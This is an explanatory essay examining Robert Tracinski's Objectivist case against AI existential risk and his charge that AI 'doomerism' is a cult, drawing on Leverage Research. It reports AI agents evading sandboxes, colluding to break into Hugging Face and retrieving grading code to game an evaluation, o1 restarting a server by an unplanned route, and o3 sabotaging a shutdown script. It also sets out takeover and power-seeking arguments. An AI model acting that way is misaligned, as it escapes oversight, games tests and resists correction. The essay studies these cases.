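# Robert Tracinski's critique of AI existential-risk arguments and "doomerism"

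## Who Robert Tracinski is and which argument he rejects

Robert Tracinski is an American essayist who writes about politics, philosophy and technology, mostly in his own newsletters, and draws on the ideas of the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand. He expects artificial intelligence to change much of working life but denies that it threatens human survival. People who think it does call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. They usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Critics, including Tracinski, use the term "AI doomerism" for the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity.

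### Career and outlook

Tracinski studied philosophy at the University of Chicago and has been a writer and lecturer for more than 25 years, according to the Atlas Society's page *Robert Tracinski*. The Atlas Society promotes Ayn Rand's ideas, and Tracinski wrote a reader's guide to her novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Around 2016 he started RealClearFuture, a website about technologies five to fifteen years away. He said in a panel discussion, transcribed as the Atlas Society's *GALA 2022 Objectivism & Technological Trends Panel* (2023), that writing about inventions saved his sanity during the 2016 election. He later started a similar newsletter, *The Free Market Futurist*.

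Robert Tracinski edits *Symposium*, a journal of political liberalism, and writes *The Tracinski Letter*. Some biographies are out of date and still call him a columnist for the magazine *Discourse*, which stopped publishing at the end of August 2025 after its funder, the Mercatus Center, reorganized; Hot Air's *A Fond Farewell to 'Discourse' Magazine* (2025) reprints the editors' notice. In 2023 and 2024 he taught writing to the fellows of the Roots of Progress Institute, which trains people to write about technological progress. Emma McAleavy, a member of the institute's staff, had that job in the program that Roots of Progress (2025) announced for the following year. Quillette's undated note *Robert Tracinski* lists him as a senior fellow at the Atlas Society, but it is unclear whether he still is.

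Much of his recent work concerns Donald Trump. In February 2025 he took charge of a running record of abuses of presidential power, which he and his editor introduced in *The UnPopulist Launches Executive Watch* (2025). The UnPopulist's *Massive Insider Trading Can't Be Ruled Out of Trump's Carnival of Grift* (2026) shows that the record was still growing in May 2026. He has also published a book on the subject, *Dictator from Day One*.

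His essays on AI rely on Objectivism, Rand's philosophy, which holds that reason works from perception of an independent reality and that ethics rests on rational self-interest. Objectivists distrust any long chain of deductions that nobody has tied back to observation, and most arguments about future machines look to them like that. They also reject altruism, by which Rand meant a duty to sacrifice oneself for others, not ordinary kindness. In her 1961 lecture "The Objectivist Ethics," Rand asked her audience to imagine an immortal, indestructible robot. She argued that it could have no values because nothing could harm or benefit it. On this view, only a living thing has anything at stake, because it has to act to stay alive. Tracinski does not cite this argument when he talks about AI, but he came very close to Rand's example in 2022, when he asked the gala audience what a robot needs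 and answered that his robot has no needs and no motivation.

Objectivism alone does not settle the question of AI risk. On the same panel, the philosopher Stephen Hicks, another Atlas Society scholar, treated superhuman machines much as he would treat a very strong man. He said that whether they are good news depends on their values, so the values built into them are "exactly where the action is." Tracinski disagreed with some of this. He said that Hollywood had poisoned the discussion and that the people to watch were those who build and use the machines.

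Tracinski is also part of the progress movement, the writers and institutes that study and promote technological and economic progress. It dates roughly from 2019, when Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen called in *The Atlantic* for a field of "progress studies." Jason Crawford then built the organization Roots of Progress, which describes itself as resting on "progress, humanism, and agency." The movement's members think that the growth of the last two centuries was a great achievement and that people could throw it away. They disagree about AI, and the movement tolerates Tracinski's position without requiring it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 manifesto, listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. Roots of Progress (2024), advertising the fellowship on which Tracinski taught, asked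 for serious writing on AI risk that would steer "between complacency and doomerism."

### What he has said about AI

Tracinski has made few known statements on AI risk, and most are short. The Atlas Society's website has reposted several, so the dates below are those of the original piece or talk where known.

- **December 7, 2021.** The Atlas Society's *Are the Robots Going to Take Our Jobs?* (2021) is a recorded talk on whether automation threatens everyone's work, office jobs included.
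- **2022.** At the gala panel he says that AI may be the first general-purpose technology since electrification, that it will make people more productive, and that it has no will of its own.
- **By late summer 2024.** "Why the Robots Won't Eat Us" is the earlier essay to which he refers readers for his argument about consciousness.
- **2024.** "A Causality Walk for Consciousness," a chapter of his unfinished book on Rand, attacks representationalism, the view that the mind is directly aware only of inner images or data.
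- **Late summer 2024.** *The AI Doomsday Cult* (2024) blames that view for much of the fear of AI and describes one group of believers as a cult. The Atlas Society reposted it on September 23.
- **November 5, 2024.** *The Birth of the "Progress Movement"* (2024), which he wrote for Election Day, reports on a conference in Berkeley and doubts the AI forecasts he heard there. The repost is from December 6.

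Tracinski's tone shifted a little between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 he ruled out, on principle, that machines would become smarter than people in the sense that counts, because they "won't be capable of conceptual consciousness in the way we are." In 2024 he called himself "a bit of a skeptic," objected that enthusiasts assumed there was no hidden barrier between ChatGPT and human-like intelligence, and ended with "Well, we'll see." This later position is a prediction, which events can test more easily than the claim about conceptual consciousness. He may hold both views, so whether the AI of 2026 counts against him depends on which one he is relying on.

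No statement of his on AI from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, so there is no sign that he has changed his mind, though his newsletters may well contain later remarks. Everything in the list is therefore older than the fullest popular statement of the case he rejects, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). He has not answered that book, but its argument is much older, and the people he attacks in *The AI Doomsday Cult* had been making it for years.

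### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The argument comes largely from two overlapping groups. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and it funds work on AI risk. It began by asking questions such as which charities save the most lives per dollar, and some of its members came to think that preventing human extinction would do more good than anything else. The rationalist community centers on the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and where many AI-risk arguments were developed. Yudkowsky also co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of which Soares is president. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, their book argues that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques," everyone will die.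 Soares was still making this argument in March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced him as someone who had not moved on when the public did.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by defining intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it. A driver predicts that the light is about to change, and steers by choosing the turns that lead to the airport. The definition covers only results, not awareness, understanding or inner life, so a machine that predicts and steers better than people do is more intelligent by this definition, whether or not it experiences anything. Tracinski disagrees with them here because he takes consciousness to be the thing in dispute, and their definition leaves it out.

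Developers train a modern AI rather than writing it line by line. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, let it produce an output, measure how far the output falls short of what they wanted, and adjust every number slightly to reduce the shortfall. They repeat this an enormous number of times. They understand this procedure well but understand little of what the finished numbers do. Training selects for behavior that scores well during training, and many different inner aims would produce the same behavior there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which "trained" human beings only to leave descendants but produced creatures who like sweet food and sex, and who went on to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception.

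The book relies heavily on this comparison, which is open to challenge. The AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued that natural selection could work only on genes, which specify a brain very indirectly, whereas training adjusts the network itself at every step, in response to what it has just done. Developers can also notice bad behavior and train against it. They therefore have finer control than evolution had, but it may still not be enough, because they can correct only the faults that somebody detects.

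When Yudkowsky and Soares say that a machine has aims or wants an outcome, they mean that it keeps finding ways to bring that outcome about when obstacles get in the way. Their example is OpenAI's model o1. In a 2024 security exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret file from a server that the testers had mistakenly left switched off. It searched the network, found a badly configured control program, and used it to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print out the file. The model need not have felt anything to pursue the file by a route its testers had not planned. In remarking that a robot has no motivation, Tracinski does not say whether he would count this behavior as motivation, or why it would matter if he did not.

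The argument then turns to instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a capable agent the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An agent meant to cure a disease and one meant to win at chess both fail if someone switches them off, and both do better with more computers. In a simple mathematical model, an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one fixed outcome, or stay on and choose freely among *n* others. It values each of the *n* + 1 outcomes by an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Every outcome is then equally likely to be its favorite, so it prefers to stay on with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 75 percent when *n* is 3 and 99 percent when *n* is 99. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

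It is unclear how far the theorems apply to real systems. They describe ideal agents that pursue their goals perfectly, with goals drawn more or less at random. Developers do not choose goals at random, and a trained model may not pursue any single goal very consistently. But the theorems do show that an agent can resist being switched off without malice or a survival instinct. It needs only a goal and enough foresight to see that being off would keep it from achieving that goal. Tracinski's picture of an AI takeover, modeled on HAL 9000 and the Terminator, leaves out this version of the worry.

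The last part of the argument is loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would win if its goals differed from ours and it had reason to gather resources and avoid correction. They do not claim to know how, just as a person playing the best chess program can be quite sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. The book does narrate one takeover scenario, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot win back, but only as an illustration. Humanity dies in it because an indifferent machine has other uses for the planet. They also argue that there would be no second attempt. Engineers can safely test an AI that is too weak to take over, but nobody can be sure that the lessons will apply to the first one that is strong enough. They therefore propose an international ban on building superintelligence.

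Many people who take the danger seriously don't accept every step of this argument. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky underrates how much people will learn from the failures of weaker systems and how much those systems may help with safety research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on a similar argument in 2021. He estimated a 65 percent chance that by 2070 it would be feasible to build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities, an 80 percent chance that people would have strong incentives to build it, and a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones. He then gave a 65 percent chance that some unsafe systems would seek power in damaging ways, a 40 percent chance that this would grow until humanity had permanently lost control, and a 95 percent chance that the result would be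 an existential catastrophe. Each estimate assumes that all the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them gives the overall risk, about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, had put the risk at one in ten for the coming century. These figures all predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. They are far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, but Carlsmith and Ord thought them high enough to justify a large effort.

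Tracinski groups these people together and describes their shared belief as "the robot apocalypse is nigh," which fits Yudkowsky but not Carlsmith. The difference affects how much he has to prove. Doubts about the pace of progress, like those he had after Berkeley, are a fair reply to someone who is sure of disaster. But someone who puts the odds at one in twenty has already allowed for many doubts, and to change that person's mind Tracinski would need a reason to think disaster cannot happen at all.

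## His argument that chatbots cannot become conscious or independently intelligent

To show that an AI catastrophe is impossible, not just unlikely, Tracinski needs an argument about what machines are. He summarizes one in a few sentences of *The AI Doomsday Cult*. The steps below are numbered for this report and follow that summary, not his earlier essay "Why the Robots Won't Eat Us" or the chapter on consciousness from *The Prophet of Causation* that he published online on September 8, 2024.

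1. Consciousness requires direct and independent contact with the world.
2. A chatbot has no such contact, because it only rearranges text that people wrote.
3. So it is not plausible that a chatbot could be conscious or acquire an intelligence of its own.

Nothing about robots eating us follows from this. To get from step 3 to safety, Tracinski needs two further steps, which he leaves unstated:

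4. Only something conscious, or something with an intelligence of its own in his sense, could threaten human survival by its own actions.
5. So chatbots and their successors do not threaten it.

Step 4 makes the argument valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise. Without that step, Tracinski has shown at most that chatbots have no inner life.

*The AI Doomsday Cult* does not mention Yudkowsky, and no remark by Tracinski naming him has been found, nor any published reply to Tracinski on this subject. In *Will ChatGPT Soon Replace Editors?*, an editor at Tracinski's old magazine, Discourse, called him convincing, but on the question of whether AI will take everyone's job. The objections that follow address the argument but were not written as replies to Tracinski.

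### The internal video screen

Tracinski uses "representationalism" to mean the theory that people are aware of images in their brains rather than of the objects themselves. When someone looks at an apple, on this theory, light reaches the eye, nerves carry a signal to the brain, and the brain produces an image, which is what the person is aware of. Tracinski describes the image as playing on "a kind of internal video screen," and he finds the same error in Descartes, Hume, Kant and their successors. Objectivists reply that the person sees the apple itself, and that the eye and nerves are the means of seeing it. An old objection to the theory is that an internal screen needs a viewer, who would presumably need a screen of his own.

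Tracinski blames this theory for both the excitement and the fear about AI, and it could lead to either. If a mind is a stream of data plus some operations on it, a computer already has what a mind requires, and more data and faster operations should make a greater mind. Enthusiasts and doomers can agree on all of that and disagree only about whether the greater mind will be kind. If the theory is false, both lose a reason to expect a computer to have a mind.

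Philosophers now mostly use "representationalism" in a different sense. Pautz (2020), in *Representationalism About Consciousness*, defines it as the view that sensory consciousness, like belief, is a matter of representing the world to be a certain way. The word took on this meaning "somewhat confusingly from a historical point of view," as *Representationalisms* puts it. Many people who hold the newer view reject inner pictures as firmly as Rand did, and arguments against an inner screen do not apply to it.

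The diagnosis is less convincing because beliefs about the inner screen often don't match beliefs about machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career attacking the idea of an inner screen, which he called the "Cartesian theater," but he thought a conscious machine was possible in principle. The neuroscientist Anil Seth leans the other way on both points. He calls perception a "controlled hallucination," the brain's best guess about what is causing its signals, which is about as close to an inner screen as current neuroscience gets. But *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* is skeptical about conscious machines, because Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. The same essay calls today's systems "arguably already intelligent," so Seth treats intelligence and consciousness separately, while Tracinski denies machines both in step 3.

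Tracinski also gives no example of anyone who came to fear AI by way of this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by its results and need no theory of perception. His diagnosis better fits Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog answered Lemoine much as Tracinski would, arguing that LaMDA analyzes statistics about human conversation and produces strings of letters, and that nobody should take its statements about its own consciousness seriously. But Lemoine was worried about Google's treatment of LaMDA, not the end of humanity.

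### Does a chatbot lack contact with the world?

Much depends on what "direct" means in step 1. David Kelley, the philosopher who founded the Atlas Society, defended the Objectivist account in *The Evidence of the Senses* (1986). On that account, perception involves a long physical process but is still direct, because the perceiver does not infer the apple from anything else. But then it is hard to see why the process in a camera wired to a neural network could not be direct too, since it is also physical and need not contain a picture for anyone to infer from. An Objectivist will answer that the network is aware of nothing. That may be true, but this answer assumes the conclusion that step 1 was supposed to support.

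In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks of MIT made the rejection of inner pictures a design principle in robotics. He built insect-like robots that kept no internal model of their surroundings and reacted directly to their sensors. His slogan was that the world is its own best model. Brooks did not say that his robots were conscious, and Tracinski's premise does not imply that they were, since he treats contact with the world as a requirement for consciousness and not a guarantee of it. But a robot insect can satisfy that premise, so it does not exclude machines in general and excludes, at most, programs that take in only text.

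Step 2 is the claim that chatbots are such programs. This was roughly true of the first version of ChatGPT, though "only rearranges" understates what a network can extract from text. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on written lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a second, simpler program to identify, from the network's internal activity alone, which squares were empty and who held the others, and it did so with high accuracy. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. It had therefore built something like a board from the move lists and was using it to choose moves.

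Othello is a tiny closed world, and the experiment has no bearing on whether the network experienced anything. Tracinski could even welcome the result, since he says that things like an inner model of a board do not amount to consciousness. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a system trained on text can only shuffle it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, went much further in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* and argued that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense." Much of that claim depends on the last four words. Someone who thinks understanding is an inner state, over and above what a system can do, will not accept a performance test as settling the matter.

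The systems that people worry about in 2026 are no longer text-only chatbots. Many take in images. Developers also run them as agents, in a loop where the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it on a real computer, and the model uses the result to choose its next command. If a command fails, the model tries something else. An agent's contact with the world may be limited, but it does get feedback on its actions. Developers also train models by letting them attempt tasks and adjusting them according to whether the attempt worked, so the models learn from these results as well as from human writing.

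The best Objectivist defense of step 2 is probably about concepts. Rand thought that a child forms the concept "table" by seeing several tables, noticing how they resemble one another and differ from chairs, and setting aside their exact sizes and shapes. The word comes last and stands for what the child has seen, whereas a language model gets the word first, from other people's sentences. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a parody by the literary scholar Hollis Robbins, captures this well. In it, Rand referees a dispute about AI between the blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and says that the machine "perceives nothing" and therefore cannot form concepts. Rand's actual theory should have testable consequences. If words without percepts are empty, a system built on them should go wrong as soon as other people's sentences stop being a guide, and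 a definition of "concept" cannot establish in advance whether it will.

Step 3 may still be right about consciousness. Asked whether a language model might be conscious, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang answered, "No. Absolutely not." The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who quotes him in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, thinks that nobody has a conclusive argument either way and that neither side should be very confident. Tracinski's particular reason for doubt gets weaker as developers attach more cameras and tools, but Seth's doesn't, because those additions don't make a computer alive.

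### From "not conscious" to "not dangerous"

Even if no machine will ever be conscious, nearly all of the case for worry remains. None of the six conditions in Carlsmith's estimate requires the system to feel anything, so a reader who becomes certain that it doesn't has no reason to change any of the probabilities.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made the same point about his own fears. When the question came up after a speech on AI risk, he answered that whether the systems are truly sentient is "not load-bearing at all" for him (Clark, 2025, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*). He is frightened by, for example, situational awareness, a model's apparent grasp of what it is and of its circumstances. He takes it as a symptom of something complicated inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict. His answer doesn't show that the worry is correct, but it does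 mean that Tracinski is refuting a belief that at least one prominent worrier says his fears don't depend on.

Skeptics also separate the questions. Chiang, despite his certainty about consciousness, calls generative AI "harmful enough when we understand it as a conventional technology." The computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build a superintelligence, but in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* he expects the attempt to cause damage. Neither predicts a takeover, so they don't support Yudkowsky, but they don't give much support to step 4 either, at least if Tracinski means it to calm people about AI in general.

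One could also argue the reverse, since pity, guilt and the fear of death restrain people who would otherwise do terrible things. If Tracinski is right, a machine has none of these feelings, and its builders would have to supply every restraint some other way.

He might still defend step 4 in two ways. He could say that only a conscious mind can be intelligent enough to be dangerous. For that claim to be about danger, "intelligent" has to mean competent at getting results, and competence should be measured rather than deduced. Or he could say that only a conscious being has aims, so an unconscious machine would never set out to do anything its users had not asked for. This second defense is closer to what he told the gala audience about robots having no motivation, and an incident in the summer of 2026 bears directly on it.

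### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI had supposedly isolated them. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "AI #195," quotes a statement by OpenAI that on July 19 five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

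Step 2 does not describe these agents accurately. They may have handled nothing but text, but some of that text consisted of commands that changed the state of other people's computers, and the results shaped what they did next. Step 4 is even less accurate, because the agents pursued something their developer had not asked for and cooperated to get around the barriers in their way. A machine that merely malfunctions, like a train with failed brakes, does not do that. METR could describe a motive from the agents' conduct and written reasoning without first deciding whether they were conscious, and Hugging Face had suffered a break-in either way.

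The incident fell far short of a takeover. The agents broke in to get information about a test, not power over people, and people could take back any control they gained. They were also in a computer security exercise, so attacking systems was part of the task, although attacking this target was not. A takeover would require agents to hold out against everyone who tried to stop them, and success against one company doesn't show that they could. In *The Implications of AI*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson found the lessons "more encouraging than people realize." OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot," which is compatible with Thompson's view because a warning is much better than the harm it warns of.

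Tracinski could also repeat his 2022 advice to look at the people who build and use the machines. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026), in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards." But a company can be at fault for an attack that nobody on its staff chose to make, so holding it responsible does not imply that its AI is harmless.

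### Rand's robot

An Objectivist has a deeper reply that starts from the word "want." Rand defined a value as something that one acts to gain or keep. She held that an entity can have values only if it faces an alternative, meaning that its actions make some difference to it. The basic alternative is existence or nonexistence. The indestructible robot in "The Objectivist Ethics" does not face that alternative, so she concluded that it could have "no interests and no goals."

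Tracinski does not make this argument himself, but applied to the AI of 2026 it would go roughly as follows. The agents at Hugging Face did not want the scoring rules, because having them would have made nothing better or worse for the agents. People said the agents wanted the rules because people describe everything that way. Harry Binswanger, a student of Rand's, worked out the theory behind this in *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts* (1990), which argues that only living things act toward goals. On his account, an organism acts as it does because such actions kept it or its ancestors alive, while a guided missile only carries out its builder's purpose.

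People can damage, alter and delete real AI systems, unlike Rand's robot. An Objectivist can answer that deletion is a loss to the company, not to the file. Training poses a harder problem for the Objectivist, because it changes a network until it behaves in ways that score well, whereas Rand's robot cannot change in any respect. The network has its dispositions because similar behavior succeeded before. This resembles Binswanger's account of organisms, except that success meant a high score rather than survival. Unlike the missile, such a network can also end up pursuing an outcome its builders never had in mind.

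Instrumental convergence reverses Rand's order of explanation. Rand starts with a life to preserve and derives goals from it, whereas Turner and other writers on power-seeking start with any goal and derive the agent's preservation as a means to it. The robot argument therefore doesn't answer them, because they never assumed that the machine cared about its existence for its own sake. They also don't need "goal" in Rand's sense, since persistence toward an outcome is enough. In Robbins's parody, Rand grants for the sake of argument that a machine can have goals beyond what its builders intended, then almost immediately insists that it "wants nothing." Once she has granted that it can have such goals, denying that it has wants offers no protection.

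There is less evidence than theory about self-preservation in AI. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of math problems. It did so in 7 of 100 runs even when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied a similar setup and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. That fits Rand's picture of a machine with no stake in its own survival, but it also fits a system that tends to remove obstacles to its task until someone plainly tells it not to. The tests don't show how a far more capable system would respond to such an instruction.

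The contrast between machines and living things supports Tracinski's argument in one respect. Animals find their own food, while AI systems in 2026 run on chips and electricity that people supply. In Robbins's parody, Pinker counts this dependence as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. Their disagreement is about what people will do, so it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness.

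## His account of AI doomerism as a cult

In the second half of *The AI Doomsday Cult*, Tracinski turns from chatbots to the people who fear them. He recommends "a long overview" of the rise and fall of an AI doomer cult and quotes several passages from it without naming the author. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt probably wrote it, since her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* uses nearly the same wording. She is a committed opponent of the doomers and writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argued that rationalists and effective altruists shape the debate on AI risk and that reporters should tell readers so. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) attacked a documentary for pairing a pioneering computer scientist with Yudkowsky, whom she called "an author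 of a Harry Potter fanfic."

Tracinski takes from the overview the claim that effective altruism attracted people through the issue of global poverty and then moved them on to AI. He adds his own claims that altruism leaves people open to abuse and that the self-described rationalists rely on "a floating chain of deductions" instead of observation. His example throughout is Leverage Research, a small California organization that experimented on the minds of its own staff.

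### The bait-and-switch charge

Weiss-Blatt's evidence is mostly old forum posts by effective altruists, and some of it is damaging. In 2011 a leader who posted as "utilitymonster" told a high-school student that the movement's careers group was right to talk publicly about saving lives and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it might bring more people to "the actual plot." In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI-risk charities, himself included, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces." Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 and was happy with the focus on AI, still felt that the gap between the public material and the core members' views resembled "a conspiracy or a church."

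Weiss-Blatt concludes from this, and from a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, that the founders planned to mislead donors and recruits from the first day. The posts don't establish that much. William MacAskill, one of the founders, wrote in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. That could equally describe a trick or people changing their minds. In 2016 the careers group, by then called 80,000 Hours, openly declared AI the world's most pressing problem. A 2019 guide for members warned that mentioning only the uncontroversial causes might mislead people. Even a hostile critic writing for Salon (2022) described a gradual shift toward the far future, not a plan. Some leaders probably hid their priorities in the early years, while others were open about theirs.

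Either way, the charge concerns honesty in recruiting. It also makes it less likely that the leaders invented the AI danger to attract followers, since they kept quiet about it because they expected it to put followers off.

### What happened at Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, a philosopher with a doctorate from Rutgers, founded Leverage in 2011. He had drawn his life plan as a chart that began with "Answer all philosophical questions" and ended with "Improve the world as much as possible." Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, published in July 2026, is the fullest history of the group. She interviewed Anders and many former members, but one of her main sources is a close friend, and David Z. Morris calls her history "friendly" in *Crying Through the Walls*.

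Anders told funders that the world's hardest problems persisted because people lacked insight into human behavior. He theorized that people act on their beliefs to achieve a few basic goals, so changing the right belief should change their behavior. In a "charting" session, a member drew his beliefs as boxes and arrows while he and a colleague looked for the belief causing his problem. Nevin Freeman, an early employee, traced his unease around strangers on the sidewalk to his ideas about who counts as creepy. He says the unease lifted, but other people shook for hours or screamed.

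Members later added "bodywork," a mixture of touch and something like energy healing. At a meeting in July 2018 they reported panic attacks, paralysis and rashes after sessions. Emily Crotteau, who had called the meeting, wanted to slow down, and says Anders rebuked her for making the others less willing to experiment. By the end of that year some members believed that harmful mental objects, which a few called demons, were passing between them like germs. Anders broke up most of the organization in June 2019.

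Outsiders learned the details in September 2021, when an anonymous author who had friends at Leverage posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* on LessWrong. The author wrote that perhaps half the members lived in the organization's building, and that they signed agreements that kept them from publishing almost anything. Paid members had sessions with a trainer who also judged their job performance. They understood that they were "guinea pigs," and the group's stated aim was to "literally take over US and/or global governance" for humanity's benefit. Tracinski's overview repeats much of this but, at least in the passages he quotes, omits the author's preference for "high-demand group" over "cult" and the remark that some former members thought the experiment deeply worthwhile while others felt severely harmed.

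Leverage replied within three days, according to the dates in EA Forum's *Leverage Research*. In *Updates from Leverage Research*, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe (2021) admitted that the early years, which she had not witnessed, had "no small amount of interpersonal drama", and she praised their idealism. She also said that people underrate the dangers of psychological experiments and that Leverage was cataloguing the harms it knew of.

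In October Zoe Curzi, who worked there from 2017 to 2019, published a much grimmer account. She described months of "near constant terror at being mentally invaded" and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Former colleagues told Laurenson that they supported Curzi but disputed some of her specifics, and Laurenson found little evidence for the psychotic break that Curzi thought one member had suffered. In 2022 Anders published an internal inquiry that attributed many of the bad experiences to the intense and unusual nature of the project. Crotteau, who took part in the inquiry, considers it a whitewash.

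Tracinski says that no organization doing real psychological research performs it on its own members. This is too strong as a general rule, since Hermann Ebbinghaus began the experimental study of memory in the 1880s by memorizing nonsense syllables himself. But Ebbinghaus could check his results by counting syllables, and Leverage had no similar check. When colleagues said they could sense information about one another from several feet away, Freeman asked them to put a person behind a wall and tell him whether anyone was there. None of the examples they brought him was quite satisfactory.

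### How much it had to do with AI

It is defensible to say that parts of Leverage became a cult, but much harder to defend calling it an "AI doomsday" cult. Hesketh-Rowe lists AI safety among the group's early research interests, and the 2015 training for new staff covered what to take seriously about AI. But Laurenson reports that most members ruled out AI research early on because they had concluded that nobody could do it safely. They evidently thought AI was dangerous, but they didn't spend most of their time on it, and in late 2018 they were terrified of one another's demons rather than of AI. The LessWrong post does not mention AI among the group's aims. Before he met Anders, Freeman had been giving half his salary to people working on AI, and he then redirected the money to Anders. Two other employees founded the magazine *Palladium*, which later published Ben Landau-Taylor's *The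 Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*.

Leverage did belong to the world that Tracinski is attacking. It ran the first two summits of the effective altruism movement, in 2013 and 2014. It also has ties to Tracinski's own world, the progress movement, though these don't show that the movement is a cult. In 2021 the smaller organization that survived under the same name helped run a workshop on obstacles to science and technology, where Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who had launched progress studies, gave keynote talks.

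A year after Tracinski's essay, the rationalist Ozy Brennan published better evidence for his view. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people and counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The worst were the Zizians, whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. Brennan thinks fear of AI made people easier to exploit. People who expect human extinction and lack the skills to help prevent it may join any project that promises them a role, or submit to endless sessions meant to fix whatever is holding them back.

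Brennan nevertheless calls the wider community "remarkably functional," and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Neither Brennan nor Tracinski compares them with other subcultures of similar size, which would be necessary to settle the question. *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, in The New Atlantis, makes the cult charge against effective altruism as a whole, citing burned-out members and a £15 million manor house near Oxford, though burnout and expensive property are also common in organizations that nobody calls cults.

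### Altruism and exploitation

Tracinski calls effective altruism "retreaded utilitarianism." He argues that altruism, in Rand's sense, teaches people to subordinate their minds and well-being to other people's demands, and that utilitarianism makes this worse by letting self-appointed spokesmen for society decide which individuals to sacrifice. He quotes Rand's warning that whoever speaks of sacrifice "speaks of slaves and masters" and intends to be the master. In *The Fountainhead*, the villain, Ellsworth Toohey, says this while explaining how he gets power over people.

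Brennan writes that Brent Dill, who led a camp at the Burning Man festival, did something very similar. He convinced followers that he would achieve extraordinary things for the world once he stopped being depressed, so curing him was worth any amount of their time, money or emotional energy. Several of Brennan's interviewees said consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong, was one of the riskier ideas to take seriously.

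Leverage fits the diagnosis less well. Anders told Laurenson that he is not a utilitarian. Many of his staff hoped to become exceptional themselves, an ambition Rand's heroes would have understood. They studied what made Elon Musk so productive, and Anders promised the investor Peter Thiel that they would find or create ten "masters" within three years.

Rand's own circle is an awkward case for Tracinski. In the 1950s and 1960s, her followers in New York studied a philosophy that condemned self-sacrifice. Nathaniel Branden, her closest associate, gave many of them psychotherapy and was secretly Rand's lover. In 1968 she denounced and expelled him, and her followers split. The economist Murray Rothbard, a former member of the circle, wrote an essay called "The Sociology of the Ayn Rand Cult." As at Leverage, the members revered one thinker and mixed therapy, work and romance, and rejecting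 altruism did not protect them. Objectivists can correctly reply that none of this refutes Rand's ethics, just as people who worry about AI can reply that what happened at Leverage doesn't refute their arguments.

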